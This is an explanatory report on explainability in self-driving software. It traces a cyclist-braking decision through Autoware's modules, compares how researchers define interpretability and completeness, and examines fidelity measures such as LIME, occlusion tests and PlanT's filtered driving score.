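# Explainability in autonomous driving: the trade-off between interpretability and completeness

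## What does it mean to explain a self-driving car?

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. The software reads cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), estimates where the car is and what surrounds it, picks a path and follows it. Explaining such a car means giving the reasons it moved as it did. The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) uses "explanation" for any intelligible information that gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. Explainability is then a system's ability to support such explanations.

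People want explanations of a self-driving car for different reasons. A passenger may want reassurance that the car has detected the cyclist ahead. An engineer wants to find the faulty component, and after a crash an investigator wants to know what went wrong and who is responsible. All of them need an explanation that they can understand and that matches what the software did. These two requirements tend to conflict, and the central question about explainability in driving is whether one explanation can meet both.

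### One braking decision

Engineers usually build driving software as a stack, a chain of modules that each have a defined input and output. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the state of the art as mostly modular, with more and more AI inside the modules. The main alternative is end-to-end driving, in which a single trained network turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. The modular design appeals to anyone who wants an explanation, because an engineer can inspect the data that passes between modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) says modular design makes debugging easier, and Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, the design document of an open-source driving stack, lists more transparent internal processing as a benefit of simple interfaces.

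Autoware's public documentation is detailed enough to trace a single decision from sensor to brake. Suppose a car running the default, rule-based version of the software is driving down a city street at 10 meters per second (36 km/h) when a cyclist turns from a side street into its lane, 30 meters ahead.

Localization gives the car its pose, meaning its position and heading on a map. Under Autoware's *Localization component design*, this module receives sensor readings and a stored map, and outputs the car's pose, velocity and acceleration at least 50 times a second. Each estimate comes with a covariance, a measure of its uncertainty. The designers expect an error of about 10 centimeters in a built-up street, with lidar and a detailed map of the surrounding surfaces. Tunnels, open highways and fresh snow can make the estimate unstable, and the module should send a warning when the estimate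 is unreliable. The software also needs a good pose to determine whether the cyclist is in the car's lane.

Perception turns camera images, lidar points and radar detections, along with the car's own position and the map, into a description of the scene. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, detectors first find objects, a tracker then gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity, and a predictor estimates where it may go next. The cyclist becomes one entry in a list. In Autoware's message format, that entry holds a probability that the object exists, a class label such as BICYCLE with its own probability, a position and velocity with their uncertainties, and one or more predicted paths. Perception also sends the planner the positions of obstacle points, a map of blind spots and the state of the traffic lights. It sends no camera images, so the planner can't check a label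 against the original picture.

Planning combines all this with the route and the speed limit. Autoware's *Planning component design* describes its output as a trajectory, a sequence of positions, speeds and accelerations that usually covers the next 10 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, or about a hundred points. Smaller modules inside the planner handle crosswalks, stop lines, lane changes and other situations. One of them stops the car for an obstacle on its path. According to Autoware, this module places a stop point at a set margin in front of the obstacle and computes the braking required. A car at speed *v* with distance *d* left to the stop point needs a steady deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*). With a margin of 5 meters, the car has 25 meters to stop and must decelerate at 2 meters per second squared, which is ordinary braking. If the cyclist had appeared when the car was only 8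 meters from the stop point, the required deceleration would have been 6.25 meters per second squared.

The obstacle-stop module has a braking limit for such cases. If a planned stop would exceed that limit, the module cancels the stop, because its designers did not intend the module for emergencies. A separate checker further down the chain handles emergency braking. A validation step checks that the trajectory is safe before it leaves the planner.

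The control component uses the car's current motion to compute how to follow the trajectory it receives. Autoware's *Control component design* lists what its command contains: a target steering angle and how fast to reach it, and a target speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A gate then selects this command, a human operator's command or an emergency command, and limits abnormal values, such as those that would cause a sudden swerve. Finally, a converter uses a table for this model of car to find how far to press the brake pedal for the target deceleration.

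When the car slows down for the cyclist, the controller receives only a trajectory of a hundred points with falling speeds. The trajectory doesn't include the cyclist or the reason for slowing down. Anyone who wants the reason has to look earlier in the processing chain and decide how much of the chain to include in the explanation.

### Two ways to judge an account of it

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), an MIT survey of methods for explaining machine learning, proposed two criteria for judging an explanation, interpretability and completeness. Interpretability is the aim of describing a system's internals in a way that humans can understand. The description must be simple enough for the particular reader and use vocabulary that is meaningful to them. Completeness is the aim of describing the system's operation accurately. Gilpin and colleagues consider an explanation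 more complete when it lets someone anticipate the system's behavior in more situations. Other researchers define completeness differently, some of them as how much of the system an explanation mentions.

A car's dashboard might display the sentence "I braked for a cyclist." This explanation is true and highly interpretable, since any passenger knows all the words, but it supports far fewer correct predictions about what the car will do next time than it seems to. At its default settings, *Road User Stop*, one of Autoware's stopping modules, counts bicycles and pedestrians but not motorcycles or objects that perception has labeled unknown, though another module may still stop the car for them. A passenger who read only the dashboard would naturally conclude that the car brakes for people on two wheels. The sentence also leaves out the braking limit.

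The other extreme is a complete explanation that nobody would read. Gilpin and colleagues note that a self-contained program such as a neural network can always be explained completely by revealing every mathematical operation and every parameter. They also report that ResNet, a widely used network for classifying images, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single image. At 500 numbers to a page, the parameters alone would fill 100,000 pages. A reader who checked one operation per second, without sleep, would need more than 300 years to get through one image, and a car's perception module processes a stream of them.

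The remark needs an adjustment for cars, because what a car does depends on what its sensors read. An account of this particular stop would therefore need the sensor recording as well as the printout. With both, a computer could rerun the software and reproduce the command, but a person could not predict anything from them.

Autoware's own short account of a stop falls somewhere between the sentence and the printout. The planner publishes what Autoware's *Planning factors* describes as information for operators, passengers and people near the vehicle. In the cyclist example, the message could contain the code "route-obstacle", the position where the car will stop, the distance to that position, and a status that changes from APPROACHING to STOPPED. It is more exact than the dashboard sentence about where the car will stop (in 25 meters), but unlike that sentence, it doesn't identify the obstacle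 as a cyclist. When the car slows to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead, the responsible module marks its behavior as unknown, and the default software discards the message. The format includes a code for this situation, but no module in the current version sends it.

Gilpin and colleagues argue that adding detail to an explanation usually makes it harder to read. In their view, the most accurate explanations are hard for people to interpret, and the most readable ones often have little predictive power. They recommend that explanation methods let users choose from a range of descriptions, from the most interpretable to the most complete, instead of aiming for one correct level of detail. Researchers should then judge a method by how it performs across that whole range.

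### The trade-off, module by module

The Gilpin survey covers machine learning in general. *Towards Explainability in Modular Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2022) applies the survey's two criteria, interpretability and completeness, to the driving stack. This position paper from the University of Pennsylvania argues that designers should treat explainability in each module as a balance between the two, and it uses the group's own recent systems as illustrations. In each case, the group wants to quantify the uncertainty at every step of a decision and trace where the outcome came from.

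Zheng and colleagues want better explainability partly because the public distrusts self-driving cars. They cite a September 2017 poll by Morning Consult and Politico in which 16% of respondents said they were very likely to ride in an autonomous vehicle and 28% said they were not likely to at all. Only 22% thought self-driving cars were safer than the average human driver, while 35% thought they were less safe. Zheng and colleagues conclude that better explainability is a necessity. The poll does not establish this, because people can distrust a car for reasons that no explanation would remove, such as a history of crashes.

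Their other motive, assigning blame after an accident, is more convincing. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate it with the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology. A girl named Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving car with nobody in it hits her. There are no witnesses, so evidence about the cause has to come from the vehicle, including what it detected and which road rules and signs it acted on. In a modular stack, an investigator could also ask which step failed. Perception may have missed the girl, localization may have put the car in the wrong place, or the planner may have cancelled the stop even though she was in its list of objects. A different party may be responsible in each case.

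These two motives require different kinds of explanation. A persuasive explanation can raise trust even if it is inaccurate, but an inaccurate explanation is useless to an investigator, however clear it is. Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to increase trust with a simplified description whose limitations users cannot understand. By that standard, a car that reports "I braked for a cyclist" should come with some indication of when it would not have braked.

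Zheng and colleagues work through three case studies, one for each of three modules:

- For localization, Local_INN is an invertible neural network: it estimates a pose from a lidar scan, and engineers can also run it the other way, from a pose to the scan it would expect there.
- For planning, a game-theoretic racing planner picks its moves on a two-dimensional scale of aggressiveness and restraint instead of among raw trajectories.
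- For control, a set of safety filters takes the output of a neural network controller and maps it into a set of commands that a mathematical condition defines as safe.

The paper has no separate case study on object detection, although its abstract lists perception among the modules it addresses. In the braking example, the perception module classified a pattern of lidar points and pixels as a BICYCLE.

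### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

One way to make a system explainable is to make it readable by design. A decision tree is the standard example, since a reader can follow its branches from the input to the result. Autoware's rule-based planner is also readable, because a programmer can find the rule that inserted a stop point and see why the car stopped. Such systems are mostly readable by specialists, however. Omeiza and colleagues do not expect laypeople to understand interpretable models quickly, but argue that these models make it easier to produce plain-language explanations for laypeople.

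The other kind is the post-hoc explanation, which researchers produce for a system that nobody designed to explain itself. *Multimodal Framework for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives saliency maps as an example: pictures that highlight the parts of a camera image with the most influence on a network's output. Another technique is to fit a proxy model, a simpler model that imitates the complex one closely enough to stand in for it. (Accident investigators also say "post-hoc", but they just mean after the event. An investigator can perfectly well read the logs of a system that was readable from the start.)

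A post-hoc explanation may have little to do with the decision it is supposed to explain. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites tests in which experimenters scrambled a network's weights or its training labels and found that many saliency maps did not change. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a scrambled one cannot reveal much about what the training produced. The paper proposes a network that outputs the driving action and a verbal reason in the same pass, and argues that this eliminates mismatches between them. That claim is too strong, because computing two things together does not make one the cause of the other. Gilpin and colleagues had already warned that a system can generate a reasonable-sounding explanation while deciding by unreasonable rules.

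A passenger who reads "I braked for a cyclist" on the dashboard cannot tell from the words how the sentence was produced. If the software prints it because the obstacle-stop rule fired on an object labeled BICYCLE, the sentence is a faithful explanation, meaning that it reflects the causes of the braking. If a second network composed it from the video and the fact that the car slowed down, it may be only a plausible story.

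A modular stack can contain both kinds of system, and the balance between them can shift without changing the interfaces. Autoware offers a learned planner as an alternative to its rules, which an engineer can select with one launch setting. The same validator checks the result, and the control module still receives a trajectory. But a trained network now produces that trajectory, so a programmer has no obstacle-stop rule to look up.

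## Do researchers mean the same thing by completeness?

Researchers in autonomous driving use "completeness" to mean at least three different things, and part of the confusion comes from how Zheng and colleagues restate the idea they took from MIT.

Gilpin and colleagues treat interpretability and completeness as two requirements. An explainable system has to meet both, so they hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but not the reverse. They bring in the trade-off afterwards, when they advise offering several descriptions that range from very simple to very accurate. Zheng and colleagues summarize this in one sentence, saying that Gilpin and colleagues propose explainability "as the trade-off" itself, and take the same view in their own conclusion.

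### From two requirements to a trade-off

Under the original wording, a system becomes more explainable when engineers make its explanations more accurate without making them harder to read. By Gilpin's standard, the dashboard sentence "I braked for a cyclist" is not complete enough, and a printout of every parameter is not interpretable enough. If explainability is the trade-off itself, it is hard to say what either explanation lacks. Both are points on the same curve, and a trade-off is a relation between two quantities, with no better or worse end.

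Zheng and colleagues do not consistently define explainability as a trade-off between interpretability and completeness. Elsewhere they describe the task as "balancing" the two aims, which is closer to the original definition, and they report a control method that gains completeness "with no loss on interpretability". This is plainly an improvement if explainability consists of two requirements. But if it consists of a trade-off, they have found a case without one, and they cannot use their definition to call the result more explainable.

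The restatement also changes what the designer varies. Gilpin and colleagues keep the system the same and vary how detailed its description is. Zheng and colleagues mostly compare different systems, such as two safety filters, or a planner that works in a simplified space and one that doesn't. A difference in "completeness" may then lie in how accurately the systems are described or in the systems themselves, so the term can also cover how well they drive.

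### Internals or actions

In their introduction, Zheng and colleagues correctly repeat Gilpin's definition of interpretability as a description of a system's internals that people can understand, but in their conclusion they refer instead to the interpretability "of the machine's actions".

Understanding what a car does is different from understanding how its software works. A passenger can understand braking for a cyclist without knowing anything about the software, but an account of the internals would have to mention the BICYCLE label and its probability, the stop point and the braking limit. Zheng and colleagues, for example, describe races in which their car meets a cautious opponent, becomes steadily more aggressive and wins. That description is easy to follow, but it leaves out the model that the planner's choice depends on, which predicts regret values (roughly, how much better another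 move would have done).

Other researchers have named this difference. Omeiza and colleagues separate data-driven explanations, which explain the output of a trained model, from goal-driven ones, which explain an agent's behavior by its plans and goals. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) calls a decision justifiable if someone can explain why it was good, whether or not they can explain how the system computed it. Zheng and colleagues mostly justify the racing planner's decisions in this sense. That may satisfy a spectator, but an investigator in the Molly case needs to know what the software computed.

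Some of the looseness comes from Gilpin and colleagues rather than Zheng and colleagues. In their introduction, Gilpin and colleagues say that complete systems should be able to defend their actions, answer relevant questions and be audited. These are abilities of a system, but a few paragraphs later they use completeness to mean the accuracy of a description. The two ideas are compatible, since a system needs accurate descriptions to pass an audit, but a reader who stopped at the introduction could understand completeness much more broadly.

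### Three things called completeness

Three statements about the stop for the cyclist show how the senses differ.

- **Accurate description:** "At its default settings, Road User Stop counts pedestrians and bicycles but not motorcycles." This concerns a single module. It is correct, and it lets the reader predict how that module will treat a case the reader has never seen.
- **Coverage:** "Localization placed the car in its lane, perception found the cyclist, Road User Stop halted the car as it does for anyone on two wheels, and control applied the brakes." This mentions every module, and it is wrong about motorcycles.
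- **Task performance:** "The car came to a smooth halt five meters short of the cyclist." This reports how well the car drove and gives no reason for it.

Accuracy and coverage overlap, since an explanation that ignores half the driving stack will mispredict the car's behavior in some situations. But an explanation can mention more modules without predicting the car's behavior in more situations. The philosopher John Zerilli also distinguishes the two in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, writing that explainable AI has had to put interpretability ahead of completeness "and even realism".

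Task performance is much further from what Gilpin means by completeness. A full printout of a network, Gilpin's own extreme case, would still be a complete explanation if the network drove badly.

Zheng and colleagues define completeness as accurate description, but use the word differently in each module. In localization, they concede that Local_INN sacrifices completeness because it compresses each lidar scan. The compression loses detail inside the system, so completeness here is closest to coverage. This use doesn't match their definition, because someone could still describe the compression with perfect accuracy.

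In planning, they conclude that the simplified space does not reduce "the capability of the planner, or the completeness in the algorithm", as if the two always changed together. Yet by their own account, that space records only the outcome of each short stretch of racing and omits the decision-making that led to it, so a description in those terms leaves out a lot. Their claim that completeness is preserved makes sense only if completeness means the ability to win races.

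The clearest case is in the control section. A standard safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Zheng and colleagues find this easy to understand, but object that it is incomplete "in the sense of controlling the system in the optimal way". Here, completeness refers to how well the car does its job rather than to a description. They also treat performance comparable to that of an established control method as a sign of "high completeness".

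### How the driving surveys define their terms

Zheng and colleagues cite three earlier surveys of explainable driving, and none of them defines explainability as they do. The closest is *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021), a review of camera-based driving networks by researchers at Valeo, a car-parts maker, and Sorbonne University. In the caption of their diagram of terms, they describe explainability as the "combination" of interpretability and completeness, but they describe completeness as "exhaustivity", meaning coverage.

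Their main text is less consistent. They correctly report Gilpin and colleagues' view that completeness measures how accurately an explanation describes a system's inner workings. But they then add "correctness or fidelity" as a separate aspect, defined as whether the explanation accurately depicts the process behind the decision. They therefore have two terms for accuracy, and they also use one of them, completeness, to mean exhaustiveness. They later say that courts, regulators and insurers need "exhaustive and precise" explanations, while the kinds they list for passengers include "persuasive" ones. Gilpin and colleagues had warned against persuasive explanations, at least when users cannot see the limits of what they are told.

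Omeiza and colleagues have no completeness criterion, but they describe an explanation's coverage as its scope. A global explanation accounts for the whole behavior of the vehicle, and a local one for a subset of it. They found global explanations rare in the driving literature. They raise accuracy as a concern about data. Most of the driving datasets they list contain video of the road but no record of the car's internal state, so they doubt that methods built on such data will be very faithful to the vehicle.

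Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) take a different approach in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*. They use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably, and define explainable autonomous driving by three conditions: the car's decisions are acceptably safe, it provides explanations in critical traffic scenarios, and it obeys all traffic rules. A car that ran a red light would therefore not qualify, even if it explained why flawlessly. They use "complete" to describe the controller, which they write as a function *C*: *E* → *A* from a set of situations *E* to a set of actions *A*. They require this function to be total, meaning that it assigns an action to every situation in *E*, and a controller can meet that condition without anyone having explained it.

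Kuznietsov and colleagues go furthest in separating explanation from truth. Their review of 84 publications counts a system as explainable if it accompanies its output with a second output that "takes the syntactic form of an explanation". This second output should communicate the system's reasoning but may not accurately reflect the causal chain. An interpretable system is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both the output and the process that caused it. A traceable system lets an outside auditor follow the causal chain from input to output, which combines accuracy with coverage. By their account, no system that relies on a black box is traceable, and a system built entirely from readable parts may still not be traceable if it is too large.

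| Work | What makes driving or a system explainable | What "complete" describes | Does the definition demand accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | Being both interpretable and complete | Accuracy of the description | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | The trade-off between the two | Accuracy in the definition, driving quality in planning and control | Yes, though the planning and control cases do not test it |
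| Zablocki and colleagues | The combination of the two | Exhaustiveness in the diagram, accuracy in the text | Yes in the text, which also lists fidelity separately |
| Omeiza and colleagues | Being able to support intelligible reasons | Not a criterion | No |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | Being safe, explained and lawful | A controller with an action for every situation | No |
| Kuznietsov and colleagues | Adding an output in the form of an explanation | Not a criterion | No |

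### Usage since 2024

Later work has not settled on Zheng's formula, and several researchers have dropped the word "completeness" from the central pair. One is Éloi Zablocki, first author of the 2021 survey, whose symposium slides *Explaining vision-based driving models* (2025) pair "interpretable" with "faithful", defined as accurately reflecting the model's processing. The slides treat faithfulness as separate from both the scope of an explanation (one input or the whole model) and driving quality. For networks that drive and describe their driving in words, Zablocki lists a possible loss of driving accuracy and possible problems with faithfulness as two drawbacks.

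The change of vocabulary sharpens some judgments. In 2021, Zablocki and colleagues wrote that explanations of transparent systems are faithful by design. The 2025 slides mark "explainable by-design" driving models as not faithful, because a network that describes its driving in sentences can still describe it wrongly. Zablocki rates only one method, GIFT, as both highly interpretable and faithful. GIFT, which comes from Zablocki's own group, looks for general rules about a vision model by editing images and checking which edits change the output. A yes-or-no rating for faithfulness is too coarse to show whether GIFT avoids the trade-off.

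Bellone, Sell and Soe's *Glass-Box Automated Driving* (2025) is closest to Zheng in structure, since it also goes through perception, planning and control. They balance interpretability against what they call performance, and warn that language models can always produce readable explanations that misrepresent what the system does. Two reviews from 2024 use other pairs. In *Trustworthy XAI and Its Applications*, Al Nasim, Ferdous and colleagues weigh a model's accuracy at its task against its explainability. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* balances transparency against simplicity, so that explanations do not overwhelm users with detail.

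*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) makes the strictest proposal. It compares four earlier definitions and sets out requirements for systems that explain themselves. It lists completeness as an attribute of an explanation's content, alongside relevance and complexity, and makes correctness a separate requirement. It also includes correctness in its definition of an explanation, which is "provably correct information" that measurably helps someone understand. This is almost the reverse of Kuznietsov's position. If a second network made up the sentence "I braked for a cyclist" from the video, Kuznietsov and colleagues would call the car explainable, but under the 2026 definition the sentence would not be an explanation unless someone could prove it. Few statements about a real street would meet that standard, and Leue and colleagues admit that models of a system's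 surroundings involve idealizations that hinder complete correctness.

### What the looser usage gains and costs

There is a reasonable case for counting driving quality towards completeness. Gilpin and colleagues tie completeness to anticipation, and a car that drives well is often easier to anticipate. Someone who knows only that a car should follow the vehicle ahead at a safe distance can predict what a good controller will do by asking what a good driver would do, but that short description fails for a controller that behaves oddly. On this reading, better driving makes a simple description true in more situations. Zheng and colleagues criticize the standard safety filter partly on these grounds, finding its long-term effects hard to predict as well as poor.

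To support that reading, though, they would have to measure whether someone who reads the description can predict what the car will do. Instead, they measure the car's speed and a safety score over a 20-second simulation for the controllers, and the share of races won for the planner. These are measures of performance, and a car can perform badly while being easy to predict, for example if it crawls along at 20 km/h and stops at every junction.

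Designers have a more practical reason to care about performance. An engineer considering a switch to a more readable planner wants to know whether the car will drive worse. That is a fair question, and Bellone and colleagues ask it without using the word "completeness".

If the two meanings were merged, a network that drives very well but explains nothing would count as highly complete, and the conflict between interpretability and completeness would become the older one between interpretability and performance. A car that crashed would score badly on completeness even if investigators could reconstruct the failure exactly from its logs. Engineers also could not tell from a low score whether they needed to correct the description or improve the controller.

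Confusing accuracy with coverage is less obvious and may do more harm. A manufacturer could give a regulator a report on every module in the stack and call it complete, and the regulator would have no reason to doubt the accuracy of its sentence about two-wheelers.

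## Why do interpretability and completeness pull apart, and how is the gap measured?

A regulator who doubted a manufacturer's sentence about two-wheelers could, in principle, test it by taking many recorded moments of driving, working out what the car should do in each one if the sentence is true, and counting how often the car did it. The share of matches is the sentence's fidelity, which measures completeness in Gilpin's sense. A sentence that a passenger can read will seldom reach 100%, partly because of how trained networks work and partly because of how people read.

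### What a short description loses

Size is the most obvious obstacle. Gilpin and colleagues note that ResNet performs 10 billion operations per image across about 100 layers, each with 64 to 2,048 channels of information per pixel. Even a description of the channels alone would have at least 6,400 entries. Converting the network into a more readable form doesn't necessarily help. DeepRED, which rewrites a deep network as a decision tree, can produce trees that closely match the network, but Gilpin and colleagues report that these trees can be very large.

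A second limit is how much detail a reader can follow. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) describes a common way to cope, in which researchers fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut off everything below level 10. With one yes-or-no question per level, the full tree could distinguish up to about 1.1 trillion cases, and the shortened one at most 1,024. Real trees have far fewer branches, but the cut still replaces everything below level 10 with a single answer per branch. A single decision is easier to follow, because one path through the full tree has at most 40 questions, so many explanation methods cover one decision at a time.

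Another problem is that nobody names what a network learns internally, whereas engineers wrote labels such as BICYCLE into the format of the messages that Autoware's modules exchange. Gilpin and colleagues describe network dissection, which tests whether single units in a network respond to things people have words for, such as objects, parts, textures and colors. Some units do, but others respond to mixtures of patterns that are hard to interpret. Anyone describing such a unit can use the nearest everyday word, which is inaccurate, or give the numbers, which a passenger wouldn't understand.

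Sometimes the cue is easy to name, but no one would think to give it as a reason. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) found an example in a planner they trained in CARLA, a driving simulator. They placed the car behind an obstacle, with oncoming traffic, and manually turned it to different angles. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planner's predicted speed jumped to that of regular driving, although the oncoming traffic was still there. In the training data, the expert driver had turned out only when the road was free, so the car's own angle had become a signal that it was safe to go. It would therefore be natural but wrong to explain the planner's ordinary overtaking by saying that it pulled out because the road was clear.

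The last difficulty is that a short rule has room for only a few conditions, and common situations take them up, leaving out rare cases. For example, the same planner steers around construction sites, which could be summarized as "it avoids obstacles in its lane". This summary would pass a test on the standard scenarios because they vary so little, but it doesn't fit what the planner did when Gerstenecker and colleagues changed the site. The planner still swerved when they moved the site to the opposite lane, and it didn't react when they removed the cones but left the warning sign standing in the lane. The summary's measured fidelity therefore depends on which situations the tester tries.

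### Why popular explanations can be inaccurate

Herman warns against relying on users' judgments of which explanations are best. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or patience. Any simplification for the user's sake counts as persuasive, so the word does not imply dishonesty.

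Herman is concerned about using human ratings to decide which explanation methods succeed. People tend to trust and understand models that match their expectations. If passengers wrongly believe that the car brakes for everything on two wheels, they will rate an explanation that matches this belief above a correct one. Researchers then publish and build on the methods that score well, so the bias accumulates unintentionally.

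One of Herman's remedies is to build the explanation in two steps, first the most accurate version and then a simplified one, so that anyone can see what the simplification cost. The other is to write the user's expectations into the formula that the explanation has to minimize, as an extra term:

*C* · Σ (*y*_user − *y*_expl)²

Here *y*_user is what the user expects the model to do in a given case, *y*_expl is what the explanation predicts, and *C*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts their own judgment. At *C* = 0 the term disappears. As *C* rises, the penalty for contradicting the user grows. The term still biases the explanation towards the user's mistakes, but a designer can at least see how strong the bias is and reduce it.

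Herman's paper makes a general argument and reports no experiment. *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, later provided some support. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Asking people to predict what a model will do is a better test than asking whether they like the explanation, and researchers have tried it on self-driving cars.

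### An invented example

In a made-up example, an engineer records 1,000 moments of driving. The car brakes in 200 of them, 150 times for a car ahead and 50 times for a cyclist. The engineer tries to predict the braking with a short rule, "it brakes when the car ahead is near". The rule correctly predicts all 150 cases of braking for a car ahead but misses all 50 for a cyclist, and it predicts braking 30 times when the car did not brake. That makes 80 errors in 1,000 moments, or 92% fidelity.

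The engineer then adds the clause "or when a cyclist is in the lane". The clause catches 45 of the 50 cyclist stops and adds 5 false alarms. The rule now misses 5 stops and gives 35 false alarms, so it has 40 errors and 96% fidelity.

| Description of the car | Missed stops | False alarms | Fidelity overall | Cyclist stops predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It never brakes" | 200 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
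| "It brakes when the car ahead is near" | 50 | 30 | 92% | 0% |
| The same rule, tuned until no false alarms remain | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| "It brakes when the car ahead is near or a cyclist is in the lane" | 5 | 35 | 96% | 90% |

The last two rows have nearly the same overall fidelity. An engineer who saw only that column could work on false alarms, reach 95%, and still have a description that fails for every cyclist. A fidelity score also means little without a baseline, because the rule "it never brakes" is useless but still scores 80% on this recording.

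Overall fidelity becomes more misleading as a case gets rarer. Suppose that only 2 of the 200 stops were for cyclists, and that the short rule caught the other 198 with the same 30 false alarms. It would score 96.8%. Adding a cyclist clause that caught both but raised 5 more false alarms would lower the score to 96.5%. Anyone choosing by overall fidelity would delete the clause, leaving a description that is shorter and appears more accurate but omits cyclists. A regulator should therefore ask for separate fidelity scores for each kind of road user, with enough test cases of the rare kinds.

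### Four kinds of evidence

Counting matches is the most direct test, but it only works for explanations that make predictions. Gilpin and colleagues sort the evidence that researchers offer into four kinds:

- Agreement with the original model, as in the braking example.
- Accuracy on a substitute task, for explanations that do not predict the model's output. A saliency map predicts no braking, but a tester can check whether it highlights the parts of the picture that affect the output.
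- The ability to expose a biased model. Researchers build a model with a known flaw and see whether the explanation reveals it. In one such test, experimenters printed the name of the correct answer on the training images, trained some networks that relied on the text and some that did not, and checked whether the explanation method could tell them apart.
- Human evaluation, in which people rate how reasonable an explanation is, or use it to predict the model's behavior or spot its biases.

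The planner that reacts to cones would be a good test of the third kind. An explanation method that reported only "construction site ahead" would fail it.

These tests also reduce the conflict between interpretability and completeness somewhat. A short explanation can be complete about one important fact, such as a dependence on cones, if it reliably reveals that fact. Gilpin and colleagues also point out that researchers can measure completeness on the characteristics that matter most, without a full account of every decision. However, it is difficult to know in advance which characteristics those are.

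### LIME: a price on complexity

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which expresses the conflict between interpretability and completeness in a formula. LIME explains one decision of a complex model by fitting a simple proxy model around it. For the stop behind the cyclist, a program would make many altered versions of the scene, for instance without the cyclist or without the parked cars, and run the planner on each. It would then fit a simple equation that predicts the planner's decisions from what each version contained. Objects with large coefficients count as important to the decision.

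*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of robustness and explainability, writes out what LIME minimizes:

*ξ*(*x*) = arg min over *g* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*) ]

The complex model is *f*, the scene is *x*, and *g* is a candidate proxy. *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* on scenes close to *x*, where *π*ₓ defines closeness. *Ω* is the proxy's complexity, for example the number of objects with nonzero coefficients. The method picks the proxy with the smallest *L* + *Ω*. In this report's terms, *L* is the lack of completeness near one scene, and *Ω* stands in for the lack of interpretability.

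Someone has to choose the penalty for complexity, and that choice can determine whether the selected rule mentions cyclists. In the invented braking example, if each clause adds a penalty of *λ* percentage points, the one-clause rule has a total of 8 + *λ* and the two-clause rule has a total of 4 + 2*λ*. The totals are equal at *λ* = 4. If the penalty is higher than that, the one-clause rule, which leaves out cyclists, has the lower total and is selected.

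That calculation covers all 1,000 moments, whereas LIME covers only one moment and variations on it. This helps explain a stop behind a cyclist. Removing the cyclist changes the planner's output, so the cyclist gets a large coefficient even if cyclists are rare overall. But LIME usually works by removing things that are present. If there were no cyclists in the scene, its explanation of a stop behind a car would not mention them or show how the planner treats them.

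Gilpin and colleagues favor proxy models because both quantities can be measured, which lets researchers compare methods along the whole curve from simple to accurate. But these measurements are less reliable than they look. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty. For example, the altered scenes are a random sample, and another sample can produce different coefficients. *Ω* also counts terms, which is only a rough guide to whether a person understands them. One coefficient on an unfamiliar quantity may be harder to follow than five on familiar objects.

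### Covering parts of the picture

Testers can check a saliency map by covering one patch of the camera image, running the network again, recording how much the output changes, and repeating this for every patch. The result shows which regions the output depends on, and a good saliency map should highlight the same ones. A 20-by-20 grid of patches requires 400 extra runs per frame, which is why Gilpin and colleagues call the test computationally inefficient.

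Covering one patch at a time can miss objects that matter. If a cyclist and a stopped van would each be enough to make the car brake, covering either one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. Covering patches in pairs would reveal the dependence, but a 400-patch grid has 79,800 pairs. The network may also never have seen a covered patch in training, so part of the change in output may be a reaction to the gray square.

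This test has many variants. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing criteria can rank the same explanations in different orders, and it breaks such measures down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare, how to score each comparison, and how to combine the scores. A manufacturer that reports a high fidelity score should therefore say how it made each choice, because it could otherwise pick the measure that gives its method the best score.

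Perturbation tests are still useful for distinguishing faithful explanations from ones that only look plausible. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined image classifiers trained to rely on the right parts of a picture. Their explanations became more plausible fairly consistently, but more faithful only in some cases, depending on the network and the training method. If the same holds for driving networks, an engineer cannot assume that a saliency map has become more faithful because it now highlights the cyclist.

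### PlanT's driving test

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure designed specifically for driving. The PlanT model, the predecessor of the cone-sensitive planner, is a neural network that receives a list of nearby vehicles and pieces of the route instead of an image. It assigns attention weights to the items on the list, and Renz and colleagues used these weights to rank the vehicles by relevance.

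To test PlanT's ranking of vehicles, a rule-based expert drives the car in PlanT's place and sees only the vehicle that PlanT ranks first at each step. The relative filtered driving score is the expert's driving score under this restriction, as a percentage of its score when it sees every vehicle. If the ranking misses the vehicle that is about to cause a collision, the expert drives into it and the score falls.

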